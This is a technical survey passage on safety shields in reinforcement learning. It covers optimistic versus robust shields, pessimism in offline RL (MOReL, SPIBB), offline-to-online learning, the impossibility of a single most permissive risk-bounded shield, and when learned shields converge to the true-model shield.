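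### Starting optimistic and tightening later

Brorholt and colleagues propose, but didn't test, starting with an optimistic shield that encourages exploration and gradually making it stricter. Earlier shields have some of these features. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a shield whose strictness the designer can change at any time and set separately for each state. Tappler and colleagues start with a shield that permits everything, and Bethell and colleagues adjust how strict their shield is during training based on the agent's recent safety record.

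The closest tested precedent is the method of Suilen and colleagues, which separates exploration from the final policy. The agent explores with the policy that is best under the most favourable probabilities within the intervals. When someone stops the process, the program returns the policy that is best under the least favourable ones. They point out that collecting data with a robust policy, as some earlier methods do, can slow the search for an optimal one.

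They tested this on six problems, including an aircraft task, and repeated each experiment 100 times. With linearly updating intervals, the robust policy became optimal on every problem, and sooner than with the other estimators.

One test problem was a chain of 30 states in which a wrong action usually sends the agent back to the start. After about 5 runs, misleading early data made the robust policy choose wrongly, but it recovered within about 100 runs. A different policy explored, so the agent could still collect the data that corrected the robust policy's mistakes. In Brorholt and colleagues' loop, however, the shield that makes the mistakes also restricts most of the exploration.

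Separating optimistic exploration from the cautious policy doesn't make the exploration safe. Suilen and colleagues assume that the agent can sample the environment freely, and they measure how good the resulting policies are, not how much harm the agent causes while learning. Their experiments therefore suggest that optimistic exploration can lead to a good cautious policy, but they don't show that an agent could learn this way on a real aircraft.

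The timing of the switch would also matter. If the shield becomes robust after route B has had 100 trips without a violation, the upper end of B's Clopper-Pearson interval is still about 7.3%. The shield then blocks B in favour of A, and the deadlock returns just before B would have passed. Tightening the shield for each action separately, once that action has enough data for a decision, would be better than tightening it everywhere after a fixed number of episodes.

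The two phases also need different update schedules. A robust shield that changes often can restrict the agent to its first route, while an optimistic shield that changes rarely leaves dangerous actions available for too long. With updates every 1,000 episodes, an agent that prefers a route like C could cause about 400 violations before the shield blocks that route, compared with about five when updates follow every episode.

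Even a well-timed switch could become outdated if the environment changes. Suilen and colleagues swapped the probabilities in the chain partway through some runs, so that the best action became the wrong one. In these runs, the agent departed from its exploration policy 20% of the time, and the program limited the weight of old data. Only the linearly updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap. If a shield had become permanently strict and the agent always obeyed it, the agent would never try a blocked action, so there would be no new data to show that the action had become safe.

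## Why does pessimism suit learning from a fixed dataset?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a new policy from a fixed record of what an earlier policy did, such as hospital records or hours of human driving. Pessimism about rarely tried actions suits this setting because the agent can't test a promising action before relying on it, and because caution doesn't reduce the data the agent learns from. When a shield updates during learning, the same caution also determines which data the agent collects next.

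### How scarce data mislead the agent

Picking the action with the highest average recorded reward, the obvious way to use a dataset, can fail when some actions were tried only a few times. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows how. In an example like the paper's, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. The dataset contains 1,000 trials of the best action and one trial of each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave 1 in its single trial. In that case the agent picks such an action because its recorded average is 1, even though its true average is half the best action's.

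Each action's average reward is an unbiased estimate, but the agent picks the highest average, which often belongs to a rarely tried action whose few trials happened to go well. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, because the chosen policy and the estimation errors depend on the same data. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that collecting more data on the best action doesn't solve this. For any dataset size of at least 500 trials, there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data and the agent still loses almost 0.3 in reward on average.

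An online agent would take the lucky action again and the action's average would soon fall, but an offline agent can't make this correction before someone uses its policy. In tasks with many steps, one overestimate can also make every route that leads to it look good.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The pessimistic remedy is to score each action by the lower end of its confidence interval. The agent subtracts a penalty from the average reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues use Hoeffding's half-width for n trials, with the error probability δ divided among the A actions:

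penalty = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2n) )

With 11 actions and a δ of 0.001, the best action in the example has a penalty of 0.07 and a score of 0.43. An action with a single trial has a penalty of 2.24, so its score is negative even if that trial gave a reward of 1. Jin and colleagues note that such a penalty is the bonus used in optimistic exploration with its sign reversed.

A short proof shows why this works. If every interval contains the true average, then

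value of chosen action ≥ its score ≥ score of best action ≥ value of best action − 2 · penalty of best action

The first step holds because the score is the lower end of an interval. The second holds because the agent chose the action with the highest score, and the third because the best action's recorded average is off by at most its penalty. In the example, the agent therefore loses at most 0.14. This limit doesn't depend on the penalties of the ten rarely tried actions, so it holds however little data there is about them.

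Jin and colleagues prove a general version for tasks with many steps. The loss is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would incur on average.

### The data need only cover a good policy

Earlier theory usually required a dataset that covers all states and actions, including those that no sensible policy would use. Rashidinejad and colleagues need much less. They compare how often the best policy would use each state-action pair with how often the pair occurs in the data, and take the largest ratio:

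C* = max over (s, a) of (share under the best policy) / (share in the data)

If the best policy produced the data, C* is 1. If a task is a single decision and the best action makes up 10% of the records, C* is 10. If the best action never appears in the data, C* is infinite.

For single decisions, the pessimistic agent's loss with N records is at most proportional to √(C*/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. A dataset with a C* of 10 must therefore be ten times as large as an expert's for the same guarantee. The result also holds when the agent is compared with any other action instead of the best one, so the agent does nearly as well as the best action that the data cover well. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) similarly shows that a conservative update can find approximately the best policy within the part of the environment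 that the data cover.

If a dataset contains only trips along route A, a pessimistic agent chooses A, and the guarantee covers only A. The agent loses reward if route B is better, but it could not have learned that from the dataset. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the loss that comes from missing data about the best policy.

Pessimism isn't always the best use of the data, even with good coverage. If the designer knows that the best action makes up more than half of the records, the agent can pick the most common action, and its expected loss falls exponentially with the size of the dataset. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal both for such datasets and for more mixed ones.

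### MOReL: a model in which the unknown ends badly

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, apply pessimism to agents that plan with a learned model. Without a safeguard, the best plan in the model may depend on one of the model's mistakes. Their method has four steps:

1. The program fits a model of the environment to the dataset.
2. It marks a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the model is accurate there, and as unknown otherwise.
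3. It adds a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. Every unknown pair leads there.
4. It searches for the best policy in this pessimistic model.

R-max divides pairs in the same way but for the opposite purpose. The strict shield of Tappler and colleagues sends actions missing from the model to a state that violates the specification, which makes it close to MOReL applied to safety.

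Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic model is never much higher than its real value. The opposite error can be large. Even with unlimited data from the same source, the final policy can fall short of the best one by up to

2 · Rmax / (1 − γ) · E[γ^T]

where Rmax is the largest possible reward per step, γ the discount factor and T the time at which the best policy would first use an unknown pair. With an Rmax of 1 and a γ of 0.95, policy values lie between −20 and 20. If the best policy needs an unknown pair at step 10, the shortfall can be as large as 24. If it first needs one at step 100, the shortfall is at most 0.24. Missing data thus do the most harm when they concern the first steps of a good plan, as in the choice between routes A and B.

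A pair marked unknown may be safe. Kidambi and colleagues point out that the model may also be accurate there, even though the program cannot guarantee it.

MOReL had the best results on 12 of 20 benchmark combinations of environment and dataset, while the best earlier algorithm led on 5. But *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the published code has no HALT state and uses a different halting penalty from the paper. The benchmark results therefore support pessimism in general more than this exact construction. Researchers still use the construction in theoretical work. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts a milder version in which an unknown state-action pair ends the run with no further reward.

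### SPIBB: keep the old policy where data are thin

An agent can keep using rarely tried actions as often as before instead of avoiding them. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) presents an algorithm for this called SPIBB, which starts from the baseline policy that produced the dataset. If an action has no more than a chosen number of records in some state, SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability of taking it there. The remaining probability goes to the action above that cutoff with the highest estimated value. The cutoff has to be high enough to make the estimates reliable but low enough to leave room for improvement.

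Suppose the baseline took route A in 80% of 10,000 episodes, the dangerous route C in 19.95%, and route B in 0.05%, or five times. With a cutoff of seven records, SPIBB keeps B at 0.05% and gives the other 99.95% to whichever of A and C yields more reward.

If that is C, the new policy violates safety in about 40% of episodes. "Safe" in the algorithm's name means only that the new policy will probably not earn much less reward than the baseline. Even this guarantee is loose in practice, because a tight one would require far more records of each pair than most datasets contain.

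SPIBB is less prone to the exploration deadlock than a shield. If its policy collected another 10,000 episodes, it would take B about five more times, bringing B to about ten records. SPIBB could then choose B in every episode if B gave the highest reward. But SPIBB will never take B if the baseline never does.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a stricter variant that removes an action with few records if its estimated value is lower than that of the current policy. The variant improves results in practice, but the safety proof applies only to the original. If someone used the variant repeatedly to collect new data, one unlucky trip could remove B permanently.

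### A shield computed from a dataset

Galesloot and colleagues add the missing protection against accidents. They assume the designer knows the transition graph and which states are unsafe, and they compute a robust shield from the dataset alone. The agent must reach a target state without first entering an unsafe one. Their method removes blocked actions from the baseline policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline, moving probability only to allowed actions with enough records.

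In the example with three routes, a shield with a 5% threshold blocks C because of its record and B because it has only five trips, so the final policy always takes A. This policy is much safer than the one SPIBB might have chosen alone, but the shield also removes the occasional trips along B. If this policy collected the next dataset, B would get no new records.

The robust shield's guarantee carries over to the final policy, although the risks of several allowed actions can still add up to more than the threshold. SPIBB's reward guarantee is now relative to the shielded baseline, which may earn less than the original baseline.

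They tested shielded versions of SPIBB and of DUIPI, an algorithm that lowers the value of actions with uncertain estimates, on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | States | Task | Threshold | Random part of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | Reach a goal without entering one of five traps | 20% | 50% |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Paddle close to a waterfall without going over | 20% | 95% |
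| Frozen Lake | 64 | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 20% | 50% |
| Pacman | 117,649 | Cross a maze without meeting two ghosts | 1% | 50% |

For each run, the researchers collected a new dataset with the baseline, computed a policy from it with each algorithm, and measured each policy's reward in the true environment. They repeated every experiment 1,000 times and also reported the average of the ten worst runs.

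Shielding helped most with small datasets, where the shielded algorithms earned more reward than the unshielded ones both on average and in the worst runs. With large datasets, the two groups mostly performed similarly. The difference was greatest in Pacman, where the ten worst shielded runs were better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

Frozen Lake shows the drawback of this caution. With small datasets, the shielded algorithms produced policies that stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies didn't reach it either, and they took unsafe actions, so the shield was still an improvement. A policy can avoid the goal forever without breaking the shield's rules, because the shield only checks that the agent could still reach the goal safely after each action.

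Small datasets give such cautious policies because the intervals are wide. Frozen Lake has at most about 770 transitions, and the overall error probability of 0.1 has to cover them all. After 100 records of an action, each interval still extends about 22 percentage points either side of the estimate. An action that might slip into a hole therefore can't meet the 20% threshold, even if it never did so in those records. The shield can allow it only through the least-bad fallback, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Some of the gains with small datasets may therefore come from the fallback's ranking of actions rather than from the guarantee.

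As the datasets grew, the intervals narrowed and more actions met the fixed threshold, so the shield became more permissive, which online shields often fail to do. In some benchmarks this lowered the reward of the shielded baseline, which is partly random and started taking the newly allowed actions. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that suited small datasets and found it hard to set one that worked for all sizes.

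The shield could become permissive because the baselines' data covered almost everything. In three of the benchmarks, the baseline took each of the four actions at least 12.5% of the time in every state it visited. A dataset from a careful human operator would cover much less, and a larger one from the same operator might still contain no trips along B.

### Why the same rule behaves differently online

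An optimistic agent adds the penalty to each average as a bonus and chooses the action with the highest total. A proof like the one for pessimism shows that its loss is at most twice the bonus of the action it chose, whereas the bound on a pessimistic agent's loss depends on the uncertainty about the best action.

| Rule | The loss depends on uncertainty about | With a fixed dataset | With new trials |
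|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The chosen action | It never shrinks | It shrinks whenever the agent takes the action |
| Pessimistic | The best action | It is small if the data cover that action well | It may never shrink, because the agent may never take that action |

An optimistic agent learning from a fixed dataset is likely to choose the action with the fewest records. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes optimism as counterproductive offline because it leads to confident choices of poorly supported actions. It also notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data even if their true value is high. This is pessimism's only drawback offline, but online it also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would have corrected its estimate.

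Two shields with the same rule and the same first 1,000 records can end up allowing different actions. Suppose an earlier policy took route B in 10% of episodes and B never failed. After 1,000 episodes, B has 100 trips without a failure, and with an error probability of 0.001 the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its risk is 7.3%. A shield with a 5% threshold blocks it. If the earlier policy runs for another 1,000 episodes, B has 200 trips without a failure, the bound falls to 3.7%, and a shield computed from the larger dataset allows B. But if an agent starts following the first shield after 1,000 episodes, and route A meets the threshold, the agent never takes B again, so B stays at 100 trips and remains blocked.

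Whether the deadlock occurs therefore depends on which policy collects the next data. Offline methods avoid it as long as the new records come from a policy that the shield doesn't restrict. If a company trains a robot offline, uses the shielded policy to collect the next dataset and trains again, the deadlock returns, even though each round of training is offline. A dataset with enough clean trips along B, however, can lead the shield to allow B before an online agent takes its first step.

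### Is pessimism the only good rule for a fixed dataset?

The case for pessimism is weaker than the popularity of the method suggests. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study single decisions and score each action by

average recorded reward + α / √n

where n is the number of records of that action. A negative α gives a pessimist, a positive one an optimist, and an α of zero an agent that simply trusts the averages. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three are nearly optimal in the worst case, provided that α isn't too large in either direction. The worst case depends on the action with the fewest records, and if the dataset contains almost nothing about an action that might be the best or the worst, no rule can do much.

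They also prove that no rule is close to the best choice for every problem. Any rule that does well on one problem does far worse than a suitable alternative on some other problem.

Whether pessimism or optimism works better depends on what the data cover. If the well-recorded actions include a good one, the pessimistic rule finds it, while the optimistic rule may pick a bad action with few records. If all the well-recorded actions are bad, the pessimistic rule still picks one of them, and the optimistic rule does better by choosing almost anything else. When only one of two routes has a long record and each is equally likely to be the better one, each rule picks the better route about half the time.

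More actions favour the pessimist, who needs good records of only one good action, while the optimist needs good records of every action that is worse than some good one. Suppose there are ten actions with different average rewards, and a random five of them have very long records. Xiao and colleagues' formula gives at least a 99.6% chance that the pessimist has the better guarantee. In their simulations, the share of problems on which the pessimist did best also approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

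Pessimism does perform best by one proposed measure, which compares the loss with how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action from the data. By this measure the pessimist is nearly optimal, while the optimist and the agent that trusts averages can be arbitrarily bad. The measure allows a large loss when the dataset contains little information about the best action but only a small loss when it contains a lot, which is when pessimism does well.

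Xiao and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to claims, including those of Jin and colleagues, that pessimism is optimal. The disagreement is mainly about which problems to consider. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best action is reasonably common in the data, whereas Xiao and colleagues allow any action to be the best. The first assumption is plausible for records of skilled doctors or drivers, but much less so for data an agent collected under its own early shield, which may have kept it away from the best action from the start.

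Pessimism also suits a shield for a reason that doesn't depend on reward. Xiao and colleagues treat a missed opportunity and a bad choice as equally harmful if they reduce reward by the same amount. A safety threshold limits only the harm from bad choices, so it justifies pessimism about risk even when an optimistic method would earn just as much reward.

### When a cautious policy starts learning online

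Many agents now train on a dataset and then keep learning from their own trials. This offline-to-online learning shows what happens to pessimism when new data arrive.

In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining method. In the 32 where the pretrained policy was clearly better than the policy behind the dataset, they compared two ways of continuing training. One kept the offline method's penalty on actions outside the data. The other dropped it, but had the pretrained policy collect 5,000 steps of new data before any further training. Keeping the penalty reduced early losses but severely restricted later improvement. It did better in only 5 of the 32 settings, and in those 5 the pretrained policy was already close to the best possible.

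In another 23 settings, the pretrained policy was worse than the one that produced the dataset. In 13 of these, agents that reused the old data did better if they first discarded what they had learned by resetting their networks to random values. Using the offline penalty along with the old data generally made results worse.

A cautious starting point can still be useful. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on the same dataset with different degrees of optimism. The most optimistic policy maximised the reward predicted by a learned model, while the most pessimistic stayed where the model was most certain. The pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the dataset, but the optimistic one did best when the researchers changed the physics and the rewards.

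This fits the results of Li and colleagues better than it first appears. They found harm when the penalty for uncertainty stayed in force during online learning, whereas the pessimistic policy was cautious only at the start and trained online without that penalty. A shield resembles the case with the lasting penalty, because it keeps restricting the agent for as long as it runs.

The 2026 paper's own method, HiP3, keeps several policies from offline training and picks one at every step based on the current state, with a bonus for choices whose results are still uncertain. Its attitude toward uncertainty is therefore not fixed in advance. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. The next best method in the main comparison, which learned online from scratch without a dataset, scored 71.9 and 59.4. A version of HiP3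 with only one pretrained policy did worse on all 12 changed tasks.

Both papers measure performance by reward in simulated tasks, without a limit on safety violations. Their agents could drop the penalty and try unfamiliar actions because a failed trial meant only some lost reward.

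## Is there a single most permissive safe shield?

A single most permissive safe shield exists if the specification allows no risk. If it allows some risk, there often isn't one, even when the designer knows every transition probability. Several safe shields may then each permit something that the others block. This complicates comparing a learned shield with "the" true-model shield, because the same true model can have many shields that are equally hard to improve on.

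### Judging a shield by the policies it allows

With a threshold above zero, whether an action is acceptable can depend on what else the agent does. Heck and colleagues give an abstract example that we can picture as a walk past three points. At each of the first two, the agent can take a detour or a shortcut that fails 10% of the time. At the third, it faces an unavoidable 10% risk. The total risk is 10% without shortcuts, 19% with one and 27.1% with both. If the threshold is 20%, the second shortcut is acceptable only if the agent skipped the first.

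A shield that judges actions singly allows both shortcuts, because each has a risk of 19% if the agent behaves safely afterwards.

Heck and colleagues therefore compare shields by whole policies. A shield allows a policy if an agent could follow that policy without the shield ever changing a choice. Each choice is a set of probabilities for the available actions, and the shield can use the episode's full history so far. One shield is more permissive than another if it allows every policy the other allows and at least one more.

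An ideal shield would have two properties:

- It is safe, so whatever policy the agent tries to follow, the corrected policy stays within the threshold.
- It is maximally permissive, so it allows every policy that already stays within the threshold.

The difficulty is that a shield observes only one course of events at a time. If it allows two policies, it must also allow any mixture of them whose behavior so far, at every point in every episode, matches one of the two.

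With a threshold of zero, if two policies never violate safety, such a mixture of them never does either. Any violation by the mixture would follow from a particular sequence of events. During that sequence the mixture would behave exactly like one of the two policies, so that policy could cause the same violation. A shield can therefore allow all the safe policies at once, and Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the classical shield does.

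### Either risk, but not both

For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues prove that there is an environment in which no shield has both properties. Their proof uses an MDP with five states and a threshold of 50%. A coin toss sends the agent left or right. On either side it can choose a harmless action or one that always leads to a bad state. Three policies matter:

| Policy | On the left | On the right | Probability of a violation |
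|---|---|---|---|
| L | Risky | Harmless | 50% |
| R | Harmless | Risky | 50% |
| Both | Risky | Risky | 100% |

No shield can be both safe and maximally permissive in this example. A maximally permissive shield must leave L and R unchanged, because both are within the threshold. If an agent follows the third policy and the coin sends it left, it has done exactly what L would have done, so the shield must allow the risky action. The same holds for R if the coin sends it right. The shield therefore never interferes, and the agent always ends up in a bad state.

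The shield in this proof has access to every probability in the environment, but not to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

The same conflict appears with less extreme numbers. Suppose the coin toss leads to one of two forks, and each fork has a safe path and a shortcut that fails 10% of the time. With the usual 5% threshold, the agent may take the shortcut at either fork alone, for a total risk of 5%, but taking it at both forks raises the risk to 10%.

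The choice between routes A and B doesn't raise this problem because it is a single decision with no other branch. A shield that evaluates mixtures of A and B can therefore allow all the safe ones.

### Optimism and pessimism about the agent

Heck and colleagues describe two compromises, which they call the optimistic and the pessimistic shield. Both use known transition probabilities, but they are based on different assumptions about the agent's choices in situations that the current episode didn't reach. This optimistic shield is different from the one discussed earlier, which, like the robust shield, is based on an assumption about unknown transition probabilities.

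The pessimistic shield assumes the agent takes the greatest possible risks everywhere else. At the left fork, it assumes the agent would have taken the right shortcut too, so it blocks the left shortcut. It blocks the right shortcut for the same reason. The shield is always safe, but it blocks a choice whenever the agent's behaviour so far would fit some unsafe policy.

The optimistic shield assumes the agent is as careful as possible everywhere else. It allows every safe policy, but it also allows the agent to take both shortcuts at the forks. It steps in only when the agent's choices in the current episode no longer fit any safe policy.

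In the walk past three points, suppose the agent takes the first shortcut with 50% probability. The total risk is 14.5% if it is careful afterwards and 23.05% if it isn't. With the 20% threshold, the optimistic shield allows this choice but the pessimistic one blocks it. If the agent takes the first detour, the remaining risk is at most 19%, so the pessimistic shield allows the second shortcut.

### Saturated shields

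Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these two. A saturated shield is safe, and no safe shield allows all the same policies and more. Heck and colleagues prove that at least one exists for every finite MDP and threshold.

There are usually many. At the forks, a designer can pick any number p between 0 and 1 and let the agent take the left shortcut with probability at most p and the right one with probability at most 1 − p. The highest total risk is then

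0.5 · p · 10% + 0.5 · (1 − p) · 10% = 5%

When p is 1, the shield allows only the left shortcut, and when p is 0, only the right one. When p is 0.5, the agent may take each shortcut half the time. None of these shields is more permissive than another, because each allows policies that the others block.

This is a second reason an acceptable action can stay blocked forever, and it is unrelated to missing data. If p is 1, more trials of the right shortcut won't unblock it, because allowing the left one already uses up the whole threshold. A learned shield that blocks the right shortcut may therefore already be as permissive as a safe shield can be.

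A designer who wants to single out one shield has to say which actions matter more. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) give each action a penalty for disallowing it, then look for a controller that meets its specification with the smallest total penalty. If blocking the left shortcut has the larger penalty, the left shortcut stays open. Two controllers can still tie, and finding one with the smallest total penalty is NP-hard. They also show that controllers that randomly choose which actions to allow can do strictly better than those with a fixed set.

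### Building a saturated shield during learning

Heck and colleagues' online method doesn't need penalties. It lets the agent's own proposals determine which saturated shield it approaches:

1. In the first episode, the shield allows only the safest actions.
2. During each episode, a program records every choice the agent proposes, including the ones the shield blocks.
3. After the episode, the program goes through the recorded choices one at a time. It adds each to the allowed set provisionally and uses the known model to compute the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
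4. If that risk is within the threshold, the choice stays in the set from the next episode on. Otherwise the program removes it again.

The shield thus blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it in the next episode. Suppose an agent always proposes the shortcut at the forks, and the first coin toss sends it left. The shield blocks the left shortcut, but the program finds that allowing it would bring the risk to exactly 5%, so the shield allows it from then on. When the agent later proposes the right shortcut, the program calculates that allowing it too would raise the risk to 10%, and rejects it. If the first toss had sent the agent right, the shield would allow the right shortcut instead.

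Chance can therefore determine the result, which may be a poor one. If the left shortcut earns 10, the right one earns 1 and the safe paths earn nothing, the agent averages 5 per episode when the left shortcut is open but only 0.5 when the right one is. Heck and colleagues note that adding less useful choices early can keep out better ones later, and suggest using another shield to filter the early additions.

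Heck and colleagues show that it is unsafe to update the shield at every step instead of waiting for the next episode. Whichever fork the coin sends the agent to, the program would find room for that fork's shortcut and open it immediately. Each shield is safe by itself, but the agent takes a shortcut in its first episode either way, so its total risk is 10%.

Blocking actions in this method doesn't cause an exploration deadlock, because the program has the model and can compute the consequences of a proposed action without running it. If the program had to learn the probabilities from trials, it would keep rejecting route B however often the agent proposed it.

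### How much more the agent may do

Heck and colleagues measured what share of an agent's proposed actions each shield allowed in 50-step episodes. These are the results at a threshold of 20% for a "greedy" agent, which pursues reward and ignores safety:

| Benchmark | Risk without a shield | Share allowed, classical shield | Share allowed, online shield | Risk, online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
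| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 0.020 | 0.936 | 12.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0.771 | 0.870 | 6.2% |
| Drone | 24.0% | 0.207 | 0.538 | 16.0% |
| Drone, larger map | 91.2% | 0.160 | 0.733 | 19.7% |

The corridor shows most clearly how restrictive zero tolerance can be. The agent's own policy was already within the threshold, so it needed no intervention, but the classical shield blocked 98% of its actions. The online shield allowed almost all of them. In the drone task, the agent did exceed the threshold, and the online shield brought the risk below 20% while allowing more than twice as many actions as the classical one.

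The power-management row probably overstates the reduction in risk. The optimistic shield allowed every action there, yet its measured risk was only 16.5%, so the 47.9% figure seems to cover a longer period than the simulated episodes.

The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one on all four benchmarks. The optimistic shield allowed 96.7% of actions on the larger drone map, where the risk was 58.6%. A common heuristic blocks an action only if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a fixed amount. It did better than the online shield on that map, allowing 91.5% of actions with a risk of 13.9%. But it comes with no guarantee, and on the smaller map it blocked nothing and left the risk at 24%.

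The online shield helped much less when the agent acted at random. On the smaller drone map, it allowed 72.2% of the random agent's actions, the same as the classical shield. The method normally approves a choice only for one exact history, and a random agent seldom repeats a long history. A version that considers only the current state allowed 81.2%. For the greedy agent on the same map, that version allowed only 23.9%, because it couldn't account for how much risk the agent had already taken.

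### Letting the agent declare its risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved in June 2026 that their robust shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because their shield receives more information. With every action, the agent must also declare a violation budget for each possible next state, meaning the most risk it may still take from that state.

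If the current budget is y and the agent declares budgets v(s′), the shield checks two conditions:

Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) ≤ y

v(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every next state s′

The first condition is that the average budget can't grow. If the agent chooses at random, the average also covers its possible choices, and if the probabilities are uncertain, the shield uses the worst ones the data allow. The second condition is that the budget in each state must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. A bad state therefore always needs a budget of 1, and the agent always has at least one allowed action.

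At the forks, the agent starts with a budget of 5% and has to divide it before the coin toss:

| Policy | Budget for the left fork | Budget for the right fork | Average | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left shortcut only | 10% | 0% | 5% | Allow |
| Right shortcut only | 0% | 10% | 5% | Allow |
| Both shortcuts | 10% | 10% | 10% | Reject |

The impossibility proof assumed the shield could not distinguish an agent that takes both shortcuts from one that takes only the left. But here the two agents' declarations differ before the toss.

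The proof of safety treats the agent's budget like a gambler's money in a game that never favours the gambler. A gambler who starts with 5 cents and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding a dollar. The agent's budget starts at 0.05, never rises on average and equals 1 whenever a violation occurs, so the probability of a violation is at most 5%.

Conversely, an agent following any safe policy can declare, for each next state, the policy's actual risk from there. These risks average to at most the current budget, so the shield accepts the declaration.

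That argument requires exact values of V. In practice the program computes upper bounds on them, and if the bounds are too high by up to d, the shield may reject some safe policies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that for each safe policy there is then an allowed one that behaves the same except with probability at most

d / (d + threshold − bound on V at the start)

If d is 0.1 percentage points, the threshold is 5% and the starting bound is 1%, that is about 2.4%. It rises to 50% if the starting bound is 4.9%. Small errors matter most when the starting bound is close to the threshold, just as they do in constrained MDPs when the safety budget leaves little slack.

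The idea comes from a 2025 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues for known probabilities, in which the agent chooses a "safety level" for each next state. They note that when no risk is acceptable, this shield is almost the same as the classical one, because there is no risk to divide among the next states. *ProSh* (2025) extends the approach to agents that learn without a model, using a budget for expected cost, but its guarantees are approximate.

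With declared budgets, the agent also learns how to divide the risk. In the example where the left shortcut earns 10 and the right one 1, it can learn to use its whole budget on the left, whichever way the first coin lands. This gives the agent more to learn, but in the 2025 experiments the shielded agents mostly learned only slightly more slowly than unshielded ones, and they stayed within the safety limit throughout training. The exception was a task with lava in the way, where the unshielded agent learned the direct but dangerous path at once and the shielded agent took much longer to find the safe way around.

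The shield also can't protect an agent that doesn't declare budgets, whereas the shields of Heck and colleagues work with any agent whose action probabilities they can access. A program could compute the budgets for a finished policy, but it could just as easily check the policy's total risk directly. During training the policy keeps changing, so the agent has to declare budgets as it goes.

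## When does a learned shield converge to the shield of the true model?

A learned shield converges to the true-model shield if the agent keeps getting data about every action that matters, the intervals stay correct as they shrink, the transition graph is correct, and no action's risk is exactly at the threshold. Getting this data is the hard part, because a cautious shield limits what the agent tries. Some of the strongest results avoid this problem by using simulator data, which the shield does not influence.

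### Three meanings of "the same shield"

Two shields can match in the actions they allow, in the policies they allow, or in the reward an agent can earn under them.

If a shield checks each action separately, its list of allowed actions determines which policies the agent may follow, and therefore how much reward it can get. A shield that checks mixtures of actions can allow the same actions as the true-model shield but different policies. For example, after 50 trips along route B without a violation, such a shield allows both routes, A and B, but limits B to at most 31% of episodes. With the real probabilities, it would allow both routes and set no limit on B.

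Equal reward is the weakest of the three. If B gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 10, a shield that blocked B forever would not reduce the agent's reward.

Heck and colleagues showed that when the threshold is above zero, several shields can be equally hard to improve on, so a designer first has to choose which one the learned shield should converge to. The conditions below apply to the kind of shield Brorholt and colleagues use, which calculates each action's risk over a fixed number of future steps and compares it with the threshold.

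### Four sufficient conditions

Suppose that:

1. The agent tries every relevant state-action pair an unlimited number of times. A pair is relevant if the true-model shield allows it, or if it is the safest choice in a state that the agent might reach after an allowed action.
2. At every update, all the intervals contain the true probabilities, and the intervals for relevant pairs keep shrinking towards those probabilities.
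3. The transition graph is correct.
4. No action's true risk is exactly equal to the threshold.

Then, from some point on, the learned shield allows the same actions as the true-model shield in every state that has at least one acceptable action and that the agent can reach under the true-model shield.

As explained earlier, a robust shield with correct intervals never accepts an action whose true risk is too high. It remains to show that the shield eventually accepts every acceptable action. For relevant pairs, the worst probabilities within the intervals approach the real ones. The shield computes risks backwards from the last step using only averages, minimums and maximums, so small errors in the probabilities lead to small errors in the risks. An action with a true risk of 3%, for example, eventually gets a robust risk below 5%. Since there are finitely many actions, the shield accepts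 all the acceptable ones after a finite time.

### What goes wrong without them

For the learned shield to converge, the agent may also need data about actions it would never choose freely. Suppose a road leads to a muddy patch on 10% of trips, and the best action there, reversing slowly, fails 20% of the time. The road's true risk is 2%, so the true-model shield allows it. If the agent has never tried reversing, the worst-case risk in the mud is almost 100%. The road then has a robust risk of about 10%, so the learned shield blocks it however often the agent has driven it.

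The intervals have to stay correct over repeated updates because the shield can block an action it previously allowed. Suppose the shield has just allowed B after 149 trips without a violation, and the next trip ends in one. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound rises to about 6.5%, so the shield blocks B again, and an agent that follows the shield never collects the data that would lower the bound.

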